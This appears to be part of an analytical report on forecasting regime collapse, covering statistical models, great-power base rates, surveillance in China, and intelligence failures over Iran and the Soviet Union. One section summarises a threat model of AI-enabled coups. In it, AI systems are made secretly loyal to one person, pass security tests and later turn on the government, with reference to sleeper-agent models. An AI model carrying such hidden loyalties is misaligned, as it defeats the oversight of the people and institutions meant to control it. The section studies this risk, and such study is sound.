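Two of the model's forecasts show that even a good forecast can be far from certain. For the Central African Republic in 2002, the model gave a 30% chance of instability within two years, with a plausible range of 20% to 43%. Nearly all of that risk came from the country's regime type, and as a full democracy it would have had a 3% chance. For Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, the chance was 10%, mostly because of its high infant mortality. Both countries became unstable within the two years, so reading either forecast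 as a prediction of calm would have been a mistake.

### Forecasting the fall of leaders

For an AI scenario, the fall of a leader may matter more than the start of a civil war. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast irregular changes of leader, including those forced by mass protests. They counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014, or about 2% per country per year. Some of these wouldn't normally count as a collapse, such as the Romanian prime minister's resignation in 2012 after protests over austerity.

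The method first estimates whether a country is at risk at all, mainly from slowly changing factors such as wealth, and then estimates when a change might come, mainly from monthly counts of protests, threats and clashes in news reports. It combines seven small models of this kind, each built around one theme, such as protest, leaders' characteristics or trouble in neighbouring countries. The model on neighbouring countries had 68% of the weight, and the one on conflict inside the country had 29%.

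The model had an AUC of 0.839 on months not used to build it. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen month with a leadership change above a randomly chosen month without one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The test included only eight months with a change and 3,764 without one, so the score is sensitive to single cases. The model classified 99.2% of months correctly, but never predicting a change would have been right 99.8% of the time. At the chosen warning level, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its warnings came true within six months.

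The forecast for April to September 2014 gave Ukraine a 28% chance, Bosnia 19%, Yemen 10%, Egypt 7%, Thailand 6%, and every other country 5% or less. Thailand's army took power on 22 May. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), a post on the Predictive Heuristics team's blog, presented this as an answer to sceptics who think that rare political events are unpredictable. Jay Ulfelder's separate list of coup risks had ranked Thailand tenth.

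The forecast was useful but less impressive than the ranking suggests. The model gave Thailand a 6% chance of irregular change, which was about six times the risk for an average country but still meant that no such change was the likelier outcome. Thailand had a coup in 2006 and more than a dozen successful or attempted ones before that, so a forecaster who looked only at past coups would also have ranked it high. The team delivered its report on 8 May, the day after a court ordered the prime minister to step down, although the forecast used data only up to March.

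The team's forecasts for the first half of 2015 went worse. The highest probability was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, and the six other countries on the main list had probabilities between 3% and 5.5%. Even if all seven figures were right and the risks were independent, there was a 74% chance that none of these countries would see a change.

Yemen's president resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March, but Yemen was only 33rd in Predictive Heuristics' forecast, down from third the year before. The group's *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) investigates why. The group had added data from the 1990s, changed some of the models and replaced suspicious estimates of how many Yemenis were excluded from power. Yemen ranked high only if all three changes were reversed. The 2014 ranking therefore rested partly on what was probably an error in the data, and improving the data had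 made the forecast worse.

The monthly updates did pick up part of the crisis in Yemen. After large protests in August 2014, the country rose to ninth in the September forecast, and Houthi rebels took the capital in September. Its ranking then fell back, even though the situation was getting worse. News counts capture a burst of protest better than a government's gradual loss of control.

*Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) reports that by 2015 the team could issue a new forecast within two weeks of the start of each six-month period, and sometimes within five days. Live forecasts are better evidence than tests on old data because the forecasters cannot know the outcome. On data not used to build the models, the AUC was usually in the high 0.8s, but the team said it was "just starting to scratch the surface" on precision. Predictive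 Heuristics later published coup forecasts for 161 countries for 2017, continuing a series that Ulfelder had produced from 2012 to 2015.

### Neural networks and forecasts of deaths

Later researchers had more data and more powerful methods, but the events they were forecasting were just as rare. One neural network, trained on news reports and World Bank statistics, forecast irregular leadership changes in 167 countries from 2012 to 2020. For forecasts of the next month, its AUC was 0.774, compared with 0.699 for a random forest, a simpler machine-learning method. It also outperformed a baseline that guessed at random using each country's past rate of leadership changes.

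The test years contained only 94 changes in 18,036 country-months. The designers set the warning level so that 2% of the calm months in the training data would set off a false alarm. At that rate, the network would have raised about 360 false alarms in the test years, so even if it had caught every change, about 21% of its warnings would have been correct.

Its definition of an irregular change was also broad enough to include David Cameron's resignation as British prime minister in July 2016. The network forecast this one month ahead, using data up to the end of June. Cameron had announced his departure on 24 June, the day after the Brexit referendum, so the news reports in the data already covered it.

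ViEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. Deaths are much more common than coups, so the researchers can check their forecasts far more often. Their simplest baseline, which predicts no change, is hard to beat because most peaceful countries stay peaceful from one month to the next and most wars continue.

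In a competition that ViEWS organized in 2020, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths from conflicts involving a government in Africa. They forecast October 2020 to March 2021, which was still in the future, as well as past months that the organizers had set aside. A simple combination of the entries predicted better than the average entry. Teams in a second competition, in 2023–24, had to estimate the probability of each possible death toll, because a single best guess does not show a small chance of a very large war.

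Even perfect forecasts of deaths would be of limited use for predicting which governments will survive. Colombia had a civil war from 1984 onward without losing its government, while East Germany's government fell with almost no bloodshed. Large language models can now process news directly and might detect political changes that systems relying on event counts miss. But they also have few past collapses to learn from, and testing them on old cases is harder because their training data may include the outcomes.

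### What the models are good for

Supporters of these models think critics concentrate too much on surprises. *Ornithology and varieties of conflict* (Gleditsch, 2017) argues that an obsession with "black swans" draws attention away from "white swans", the more frequent and regular events that researchers can forecast. The Goldstone model supports this argument. It ranked 150 countries by risk using four facts about each, all available two years in advance, and 86% of the onsets of instability occurred in the top fifth.

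According to slides by Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, the task force's models are about as accurate as "superforecasters", people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The models are also cheap to run, cover countries that few experts follow, and can be checked afterwards. Forecasters can use both, and Goldstone has given practical advice on combining statistical models with qualitative comparisons of countries' political structures.

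In an AI scenario, the models are most useful for setting a starting probability. If a country outside the top fifth kept the 0.3% annual rate from the 1995–2004 test, its chance of an onset over five years would be about 1.5%. A country that stayed in the top tenth would have about a 45% chance, which fits Goldstone and colleagues' separate estimate that almost half the countries entering the top tenth have an onset within five years. Since the model became less accurate after 2004, a cautious forecaster would move both figures toward the average and add a separate allowance for peaceful regime change, which the 1.5% leaves out.

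## How often great powers break down, and whether AI changes the odds

The rates in the last section pool about 150 countries, and most of the crises happened in places very unlike the two leading AI powers. Sub-Saharan Africa had 49 of the 141 crises. Goldstone and colleagues note that this isn't simply because Africa has many countries. The region from North Africa through the Middle East to Central Asia had only 32 crises, despite having roughly as many stable country-years in which one could have begun. The United States and China are large and nuclear-armed, and the model puts both in its safest categories, as it does every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

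The paper's list of crises includes seven that began in great powers: China in 1956, 1966 and 1988, France in 1958, Britain in 1971, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Russia in 1994. Over about 270 country-years, that is a rate of 2.6% a year, compared with 1.9% for all countries. Seven cases are too few to show that great powers have crises more often than average, but they give no sign that great powers have them less often.

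But only two of the seven episodes, in France and the Soviet Union, brought down a regime, a rate of about 0.7% a year. The Communist Party kept power through all three Chinese episodes, including the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. The British and Russian regimes survived long conflicts in Northern Ireland and Chechnya.

### A count since 1816

Two events are very few to estimate a rate from, so it helps to go back further. The standard list of major powers is part of the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025), which gives the dates each country joined and left the group between 1816 and 2024. *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix to a book on the subject, compares an earlier version of the list with three other published lists and finds mostly small differences. All of the lists involve judgement. A major power needs unusual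 strength, interests beyond its own region and recognition as a major power, and scholars can usually establish that recognition only by looking back at how a state behaved.

The table below counts a regime breakdown when a different group took power under different rules, provided this happened while the country was on the list or removed it from the list. Under a rule from Goldstone and colleagues, events less than five years apart count as one breakdown, so the French revolution of 1848 and Louis-Napoleon's coup of 1851 are counted once.

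| Country | Years on the list, 1816–2024 | Breakdowns linked to a losing war | Other breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 209 | none | none |
| Russia / Soviet Union | 205 | 1917 | 1991 |
| France | 204 | 1870, 1940 | 1830, 1848–51, 1958 |
| Prussia / Germany | 156 | 1918, 1945 | 1933 |
| United States | 126 | none | none |
| Austria / Austria-Hungary | 103 | 1918 | none |
| Italy | 84 | 1943 | 1922 |
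| Japan | 83 | 1945 | none |
| China | 75 | none | none |
| Total | 1,245 | 8 | 6 |

The Correlates of War list leaves out Germany and Japan between 1945 and 1991, which is why their totals are low. It includes the United States only from 1898 and China only from 1950, so the American Civil War and the Chinese revolutions of 1911 and 1949 don't count.

The next table gives these totals as yearly rates. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the number of breakdowns observed.

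| Cases | Breakdowns | Country-years | Yearly rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All breakdowns | 14 | 1,245 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Not linked to a losing war | 6 | 1,245 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.0% |
| All breakdowns since September 1945 | 2 | about 460 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.6% |
| Major powers with nuclear weapons | 1 | about 350 | 0.3% | 0.01% to 1.6% |

For the United States and China, the second row is probably the best starting point. Nuclear weapons make it very unlikely that a foreign army will occupy Washington or Beijing the way foreign armies occupied Paris in 1940 and Berlin in 1945. But nuclear weapons do little against internal threats. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up, and Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government in 1999, the year after the country's first declared nuclear tests.

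The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, which assume that breakdowns are independent. Seven of the 14 happened during the two world wars or in the defeats that ended them. One shock brought down several governments at once, and between the wars there were long stretches with no breakdowns.

### How much the coding matters

Reasonable people would draw up the list of breakdowns differently, and Russia in 1917 is the hardest case to classify. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents a dataset of more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories from 1789 to 2016, with the date and cause of each ending. It codes both of Russia's 1917 revolutions as popular uprisings, although a disastrous war helped bring them about. Counting 1917 as a breakdown without a losing war would make seven breakdowns of each kind and raise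 the rate without a losing war to 0.6%.

Using a looser definition of a new regime makes a bigger difference. Djuve and colleagues count any substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders, even if the same people stay in charge. They record 14 regime endings since 1816 in France and Russia alone, twice as many as in the table above. Russia's include the constitutional reforms of 1906, Boris Yeltsin's dissolution of parliament in 1993 and the 2012 election that returned Vladimir Putin to the presidency. By their definition, a regime also ends when a working democracy extends the vote from men to all adults. In the years both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while the older dataset from Geddes and colleagues has 280 autocracies and 207 democratic periods.

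Even trained coders using the same rules disagree. When a second person recoded six Latin American countries, chosen largely because they were difficult to code, the dates and causes matched for 39 of 52 regimes. For another five, only the dates matched.

The choice of period matters as much. Djuve and colleagues list 18 regime endings in China between 1860 and 1949, including occupations and periods of civil war, and none since. That is one every five years in the earlier period and zero under the People's Republic. Neither rate is a sensible forecast, and pooling the great powers is a compromise between them. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, lists only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers after 1945, and the Soviet Union collapsed. That is one breakdown in about 126 country-years, or 0.8% a year, if Russia drops off the list in 1991.

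### Wealth, age and revolutionary origins

A forecaster can also adjust the great-power rate for factors that make regimes more or less durable. Djuve and colleagues estimate that doubling income per person goes with about 12% lower odds of breakdown in the following year. The link is much stronger for popular uprisings, with about 37% lower odds, but they found no clear link between income and coups. The overall link also weakens when they compare each country only with its own past. America's wealth is therefore good evidence against a popular uprising but not against a seizure of power from inside the government.

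Political institutions matter more in Djuve and colleagues' estimates, and those of the United States and China are very different. On a democracy index from 0 to 1, the risk of breakdown peaks at about 0.3. A country at 0.1, near the autocratic end, has about 13 times the odds of breakdown of an otherwise identical country at 0.9. Goldstone's model showed no significant gap, probably because its data leave out peaceful moves to democracy, which Djuve and colleagues count and which only autocracies can make. Djuve and colleagues' definition is therefore more useful for judging whether Communist Party rule will end.

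The type of autocracy matters too, and China's type tends to last longer than others. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), Barbara Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that autocracies born in violent social revolutions are exceptionally durable, because years of fighting produce a united elite and a loyal army and destroy rival centres of power such as churches and landowners. Such regimes have survived famines, economic failure and hostile neighbours that would have brought down others.

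China fits the description, but so did the Soviet Union, which lasted 74 years. The People's Republic passed that age in 2023. The advantages Levitsky and Way describe also fade as the generation that fought together dies, because its successors have no shared struggle to unite them. There are too few cases to estimate how fast this happens.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off. Studies of modern regimes, by contrast, usually find that they are most fragile when young. Both can be true because a state can outlive many regimes, as France has. But the premodern states mostly faced conquest by neighbours, which is a minor risk for a nuclear power, so the finding is weak evidence that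 the United States, at 250, is more likely to collapse because of its age.

### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

These rates are all averages, and a theorist who can see pressure building in a particular country might make a better forecast. Peter Turchin, a complexity scientist, tried this in 2010, when he forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. Riots and protests had been declining there for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country.

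The forecast rests on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone developed to explain early modern revolutions. The theory compares a revolution to an earthquake, where the trigger is more or less unpredictable but the pressure builds slowly enough to measure. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the formula for this pressure, the Political Stress Indicator:

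PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP, the potential for mass mobilization, is the share of people living in cities, times the share aged 20 to 29, divided by the ratio of a typical worker's wage to GDP per person. EMP, the potential for conflict within the elite, rises when there are more elite members per government job and when their average income falls relative to GDP per person. SFD, the state's fiscal distress, is government debt as a share of GDP times the share of people who distrust the government.

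The indicator is the product of its three parts, so a 20% rise in each raises it by 73%. The size of the elite affects EMP in two ways. Turchin assumes that the elite shares whatever the economy produces beyond workers' pay, so if the elite doubles in size while wages stay the same, its average income halves. Twice as many people also compete for each post. Together, these changes quadruple EMP.

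To check the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations and riots of about 100 people or more in a news-based data archive. The yearly number of each rose about tenfold after 2010 in both the United States and Britain, and France, Italy and Spain had similar increases. They conclude that the prediction was accurate, and it did do well as a forecast of unrest. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, published in 2011, had argued that violence was in decline, and many commentators at the time agreed.

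However, the test is of very little use for forecasting collapse. Turchin and Korotayev left out government crises, purges and revolutions because these are too rare in mature Western democracies to analyse. Protest in the 2010s was also much more peaceful than in the past. American demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. No uprising brought down a government in the five countries, and all five regimes survived.

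The forecast also warrants caution because it gave no probability and no threshold for how much instability would count, so a narrow miss would have been hard to recognize. It had no benchmark either. The authors had fully worked-out models for only two of the five countries, but unrest rose in all five, which suggests a shared cause such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones. They compared their American riot data with an independent database and found similar broad trends, but that comparison ends in 2010, when the forecast begins. One successful forecast, scored by the forecaster, can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

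### How datasets score the United States

Turchin's forecast was about pressure, but political scientists also score American institutions directly, and some of the scores have moved sharply. The Center for Systemic Peace maintains the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10 and which the Goldstone model uses. It scored the United States +5 at the end of 2020, just below its threshold for a democracy, and back at +8 for 2021. In 2025 it cut the score to 0, citing the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling on presidential immunity and coding the president's authority as unlimited. The drop was large enough for the centre to record an adverse regime change.

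If that coding is right, the country has moved from one of the Goldstone model's safest categories to its most dangerous, partial democracy with factionalism. Other things being equal, a country in that category has about 14 times the odds of instability of a full democracy.

Other organisations disagreed. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 for 2024 and still classed it as free. The count above also excludes the Polity event, because the country kept its constitution and electoral calendar, and the president had won an election. Much of the change in Polity's rating comes from how a small group of coders judged a single court ruling. The episode is still a reason not to treat the American rate as zero. An old democracy is more likely to be endangered by an elected leader who removes the limits on the office than by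 a crowd storming a palace, and there may be no agreed date on which the regime ended.

### Surveillance and protest in China

The historical rates come from a world without advanced AI. The best evidence on whether AI changes them is *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They examined whether local unrest leads governments to buy AI surveillance, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest.

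"AI-tocracy" combines 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, from a global database of news reports, with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

The second question is harder to answer because places that buy surveillance differ from places that don't. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is unrelated to what the police have bought. When the weather favoured protest, areas that had invested more in facial recognition had less unrest than areas with the same weather that had invested less. In the two years after winning a government contract, facial recognition companies also produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. Repression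 and innovation may therefore reinforce each other, which matters for scenarios based on the assumption that political control holds back Chinese AI.

This fits Kuran's theory of revolution. In his ten-person example, cameras that raised one person's threshold for joining the protest from 10% to 20% would have prevented the revolution. Surveillance could therefore work by deterring only the few people who would protest early.

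Censorship affects which protests reach the news, though, so the data would overstate the effect if local officials with better surveillance are also better at keeping protests out of the news. A local protest about wages or land is also far from a threat to the regime. In November 2022, people in several large Chinese cities demonstrated against the zero-Covid policy despite living in one of the most heavily watched countries in the world, and the government dropped most of the policy within weeks.

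Even perfect control of the streets would remove only part of the risk. Of the six great-power breakdowns that did not follow a losing war, crowds were decisive in two, the French revolutions of 1830 and 1848. In the other four, politicians, soldiers and officials did most of the damage. Without the two French revolutions, the yearly rate of breakdown falls from 0.5% to 0.3%.

AI could also add to the pressure. Turchin's formula has no term for AI, but if automation held down wages while GDP grew, the relative wage would fall. That would raise the formula's measure of popular hardship and, as more people became rich, its measure of competition within the elite. Whether this led to unrest would depend on how governments shared out the gains.

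### Taking power without supporters

The people around a ruler have always been a check on power as well as a threat to it, because a coup needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will cooperate. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. The report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describes three ways a small group, or one person, might use it to take over even an established democracy.

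One risk is that AI systems will be openly loyal to a leader. If robots and AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants, a head of state can push for systems that put the leader's orders first. Forethought gives the example of an army that rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.

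AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to that person. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, until some of them ran military equipment. These systems would pass their security tests and turn against the government later. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal what they are trained to do until a particular trigger appears.

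The last route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or find legal weaknesses in a constitution. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The plotters would not need to defeat a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

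Most coups fail or never start because too few people will join, and strikes and civil disobedience can still make a country ungovernable after a successful one. If the argument is right, these obstacles would protect great powers much less once a ruler can replace both soldiers and strikers with machines.

Forethought raises some objections to its own argument. All three routes need AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and the first two also need governments and armies to put it in charge of important functions. AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. The danger is much lower if no project is far ahead, because rival companies with similar systems could expose or resist a takeover. Forethought thinks that rules against helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers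 could make the risk very low. But it concedes there is a real risk that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be able to remove these safeguards.

The same tools would also help governments defend themselves. Plotters have to communicate, recruit and move equipment, and an AI system that watches for such activity would make a conventional coup harder. It would not protect against a president or party leader who controls the system. AI may therefore make uprisings and military coups rarer while making takeovers by those already in charge easier. A single rate for "collapse" would hide this change. Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* describes models that give separate monthly forecasts for coups, self-coups, uprisings and guided liberalization in every country over three years.

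There is also no recorded case of an AI-enabled coup, so the size of the added risk is a matter of judgement, but its timing can be tied to specific conditions. On this argument, forecasters have little reason to change the estimate for a year in which people still staff the armed forces and several labs have comparable systems, but strong reason to raise it for any year in which a government has handed much of its military to AI that answers to one office.

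## Warnings before real collapses

Intelligence services and regional specialists should have the best chance of foreseeing a particular government's fall, because they watch individual countries, often with secret information, while base rates and statistical models describe groups of countries. In four well-documented collapses, they usually knew the government was in trouble, but nearly all of them expected it to last much longer than it did.

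### Iran, 1978–79

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran and a close American ally, had reigned since 1941. Protests against him spread during 1978, and he left the country on 16 January 1979. Within weeks, supporters of the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini took power. They replaced the monarchy with an Islamic republic, so this was both a regime change and a leader exit.

Five months before the Shah left Iran, CIA analysts wrote that the country was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. A month later, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah would probably stay in power for another ten years. Lim quotes both judgements in *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

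American agencies were also drafting a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast by the whole intelligence community. The draft of 6 September called the chance of the riots growing out of control "relatively small", according to *Analysis of NFAC's Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (1979), the CIA's internal post-mortem on its analytical arm. By the end of the month, State Department analysts saw no immediate danger to the Shah but seriously questioned whether he would last another 18 to 24 months, and he lasted only three and a half.

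On 27 October, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked the CIA's director for an analysis of the Shah's opponents. The CIA's *Meeting with Dr. Brzezinski, 27 October 1978* (1978) shows that his questions were basic, starting with who those opponents were. In early November, after riots and oilfield strikes had pushed the Shah into appointing a military government, the agency first accepted that he might fall, which gave it a lead time of about ten weeks.

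Notes to the House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978* show that the U.S. government's daily intelligence summaries had reported signs of the Shah's weakness for months. In January 1978, one summary described his Islamic opponents as stronger than at any time since 1963, and by May another reported little room for compromise. In September, however, both reported that he seemed to have recovered his self-confidence, and the CIA's daily generally stressed that he and his army could cope.

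Other observers were no better at foreseeing the Shah's fall. As Kuran recounts, the Soviet Union supported the Shah until the last few weeks. The leaders of Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe. Khomeini predicted the monarchy's fall in public, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Even Khomeini did not know when the Shah would fall, so better spying could not have revealed the date.

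Israel may be a partial exception. Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *Forecasting a Hurricane* that Israel judged the Iranian revolution correctly because its representatives knew the language and could talk to ordinary Iranians. Uri Lubrani, who headed the Israeli mission in Tehran, forecast that the Shah would fall and that Iran's form of government would change drastically. *Seven Black Swans* quotes his very personal estimate that this would take "more or less five years", but the Shah fled eight months later.

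Other Israelis remember it differently. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, lists Israel among the countries whose services missed the strength of the opposition, and a former analyst who briefed Israel's leaders calls the revolution "a numbing intelligence failure" in The Forward's *The Mideast Uncertainty Principle*. These accounts and Lubrani's could both be true if he was right and headquarters did not act on his view. Even so, his estimate of the time left was about seven times too long.

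### Beliefs that events could not disprove

The political scientist Robert Jervis was the main author of the CIA's post-mortem, written in the spring of 1979 while he was a consultant to the agency (National Security Archive, 2019). He concluded that analysts went wrong mainly because of what they already believed when the crisis began. He found no case in which they had overlooked a substantial body of data.

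Most of them believed that the Shah would use force if the unrest became serious, and that the opposition would split. Almost nothing short of a crisis that shook the regime could count against either belief. If the Shah held back one day, he might still crack down the next, and his restraint even suggested that he did not think the situation was serious. Similarly, an opposition that was united one month might split the next.

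Such a belief changes slowly when protests are moderate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 90% sure the Shah will crack down when he has to. In a week of moderate protest, a ruler who is willing to use force will still hold back 95% of the time, while an unwilling one always will. After ten weeks without a crackdown, the analyst should still be 84% sure. But if the protests get so large that a willing ruler would crack down in half of all weeks, four weeks of restraint should cut the analyst's confidence from 90% to 36%. Inaction is much stronger evidence when protests are large, so the analyst has to decide in advance how much unrest would lead a willing ruler to crack down.

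No CIA paper in the period focused on whether the Shah's regime could fall or whether he would use force. The analysts mostly wrote short daily items about the latest reports, so they had little reason to return to the larger question as evidence accumulated. That evidence included visitors' descriptions of a depressed and uncertain Shah, who asked of the protesters in May 1978, "Can so many all be crazy?" The analysts also believed both that the Shah would use force and that the opposition would split, but these beliefs conflicted. A crackdown would probably have united the opposition, and waiting for a split gave the protests time to grow.

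Analysts had some reason to trust the Shah's staying power. At the end of the 1950s, their predecessors had thought revolutionary change almost certain without major reform, but he had then ruled for nearly two more decades. They also had little information. The CIA had four full-time Iran analysts, Lim reports, and its post-mortem mentions a transcript of only one of the many recordings Khomeini was sending into the country. According to Takeyh, CIA director Stansfield Turner admitted that the agency had not foreseen Khomeini uniting the opposition at the age of 78, after 15 years in exile.

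Jervis recommended that analysts make sharp, explicit predictions and present the evidence for and against several interpretations. But he did not think better methods would have greatly changed the result, because analysts could hardly have recognized the danger much before September. On that view, good practice would have let them recognize it about two months earlier than they did.

### The Soviet Union, 1985–91

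The Soviet Union formally ceased to exist on 31 December 1991. The Communist Party had lost power and the country had split into 15 states, so this was both a regime change and a state breakdown. American agencies wrote a great deal about the country, and the CIA later released many of the documents. The table shows the main judgements. *At Cold War's End* (Fischer) reprints most of them, and *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz, 2008) quotes others.

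| Date | Type of document | Main judgement | Months before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Joint estimate | Domestic problems will not challenge Kremlin control | 73 |
| April 1989 | CIA paper | Less stable than at any time since the purges of the 1930s | 32 |
| November 1989 | Joint estimate | Turmoil is manageable and Gorbachev is fairly secure for two years | 25 |
| November 1990 | Joint estimate | Further decline, but probably no disintegration within a year | 13 |
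| April 1991 | CIA memo | Hardliners are preparing for a possible takeover | 8 |
| June 1991 | Joint estimate | The country in its present form will not exist in five years | 6 |
| 17 August 1991 | President's daily brief | Hardliners may soon use force | 4 |

Berkowitz and Richelson, in *The CIA Vindicated*, defend the 1985 estimate by pointing out that its five-year forecast of stability ended just before the collapse. But its drafters wrote that the troubles would not threaten the system "over the next five years, and for the foreseeable future", and that the regime would be grappling with them until well beyond the 1980s, so the estimate was wrong about more than the last few months. Berkowitz also offers a better defence. He thinks the outcome was still open, and that the Soviet state could have survived 10 to 15 years longer under a harsher leader.

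By 1989, the CIA was more pessimistic than the other agencies. Its paper *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev* (1989) compared the situation with Stalin's purges, and Berkowitz quotes its warning that an attempted coup was possible. In the joint estimate of November 1989, most analysts still expected the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to continue his reforms without mass repression. They also thought concessions and warnings would probably weaken the Baltic republics' push to secede. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence formally disagreed, seeing a significant chance that Gorbachev would progressively lose control. The dissent was right, but a policymaker who read only the majority view would have missed it.

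The same estimate misjudged two men who helped lead the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. It described Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, as Gorbachev's political ally and an outspoken advocate of reform, and Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, as personally beholden to Gorbachev.

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies gave rough probabilities for the Soviet Union's next year. They put the chance of deterioration short of anarchy at close to even, and the chances of anarchy, military intervention and real progress toward a new system at one in five or less each. They judged the probability of a coup "much lower" than that of military intervention in general, and wrote that the military and security services posed no serious challenge to Gorbachev. The coup came nine months later. If "much lower" meant about 5%, the forecast earns a Brier score of 0.90 on that event, where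 the worst possible score is 1. But a single event cannot show that 5% was a bad estimate, and the central forecast was literally correct, since the Soviet Union lasted a few weeks past the one-year horizon.

"The Soviet Cauldron", a CIA memo of 25 April 1991, came closest to predicting how the collapse would happen. It expected any takeover to begin in Moscow with the arrest or killing of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian leader, and the seizure of the media. It also expected the plotters to form a "committee of national salvation", probably under a less discredited name, and doubted that they had enough reliable troops to succeed even in the short term. In August the plotters called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency, failed to arrest Yeltsin, and gave up within three days. But the memo listed a coup as only one of several possible explosions, and it predicted a breakup by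 the end of the decade, "if not earlier", when the breakup was eight months away.

On 17 August, Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, showed President George H. W. Bush a CIA warning that hardliners might be about to act. The plotters acted the next day. Gates remembered this as a warning, while Bush recalled that it gave no specific information on what might happen or when. Berkowitz thinks the CIA could have supplied those details only with a source among the plotters, and points out that Gorbachev did not know either.

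Warnings also came from outside the intelligence agencies. In July 1990, the US embassy in Moscow sent a cable, drafted by its political counsellor, Raymond Smith, about the possible collapse of the Soviet Union. According to a 2011 account in The Foreign Service Journal, the embassy did not want a formal finding that a breakup was possible or likely, because it would inevitably have leaked and might have provoked a successful coup by hardliners. An official forecast can therefore understate the risk of collapse even when the officials behind it are worried.

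### Did the CIA fail?

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that the CIA had "failed in its single, overriding defining mission", and in 1995 he introduced a bill to abolish it. He relied heavily on a 1991 article by Turner, the former director, who condemned "the enormity of this failure". Berkowitz argues that Turner was describing his own time in office, which ended in 1981, and that the later estimates were still secret when the article appeared. Berkowitz found no case where Moynihan quoted an actual intelligence document. MacEachin also rejects the charge in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, but both men had worked for the CIA, MacEachin as a senior officer and Berkowitz at the start of his career.

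The documents support the intelligence agencies' defenders on 1989 to 1991 and their critics on the years before. The agencies had reported a slowing Soviet economy since the 1970s, although the CIA estimated growth at about 2% a year in the early 1980s, when it was close to zero. They did not forecast that the slowdown would end the Soviet system, and once they saw a political crisis, they usually expected events later than they happened. Fischer concludes that the agencies often foresaw developments correctly but misjudged how long they would take. They also warned of widespread famine and civil war, which did not come.

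### Outsiders who expected a Soviet breakdown

Several people with no secret information forecast the Soviet collapse long before it happened. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969. He expected a war with China to begin between 1975 and 1980, exhaust the regime and allow the non-Russian republics to break away. He was about seven years early and the war never came, but the country did break up along national lines.

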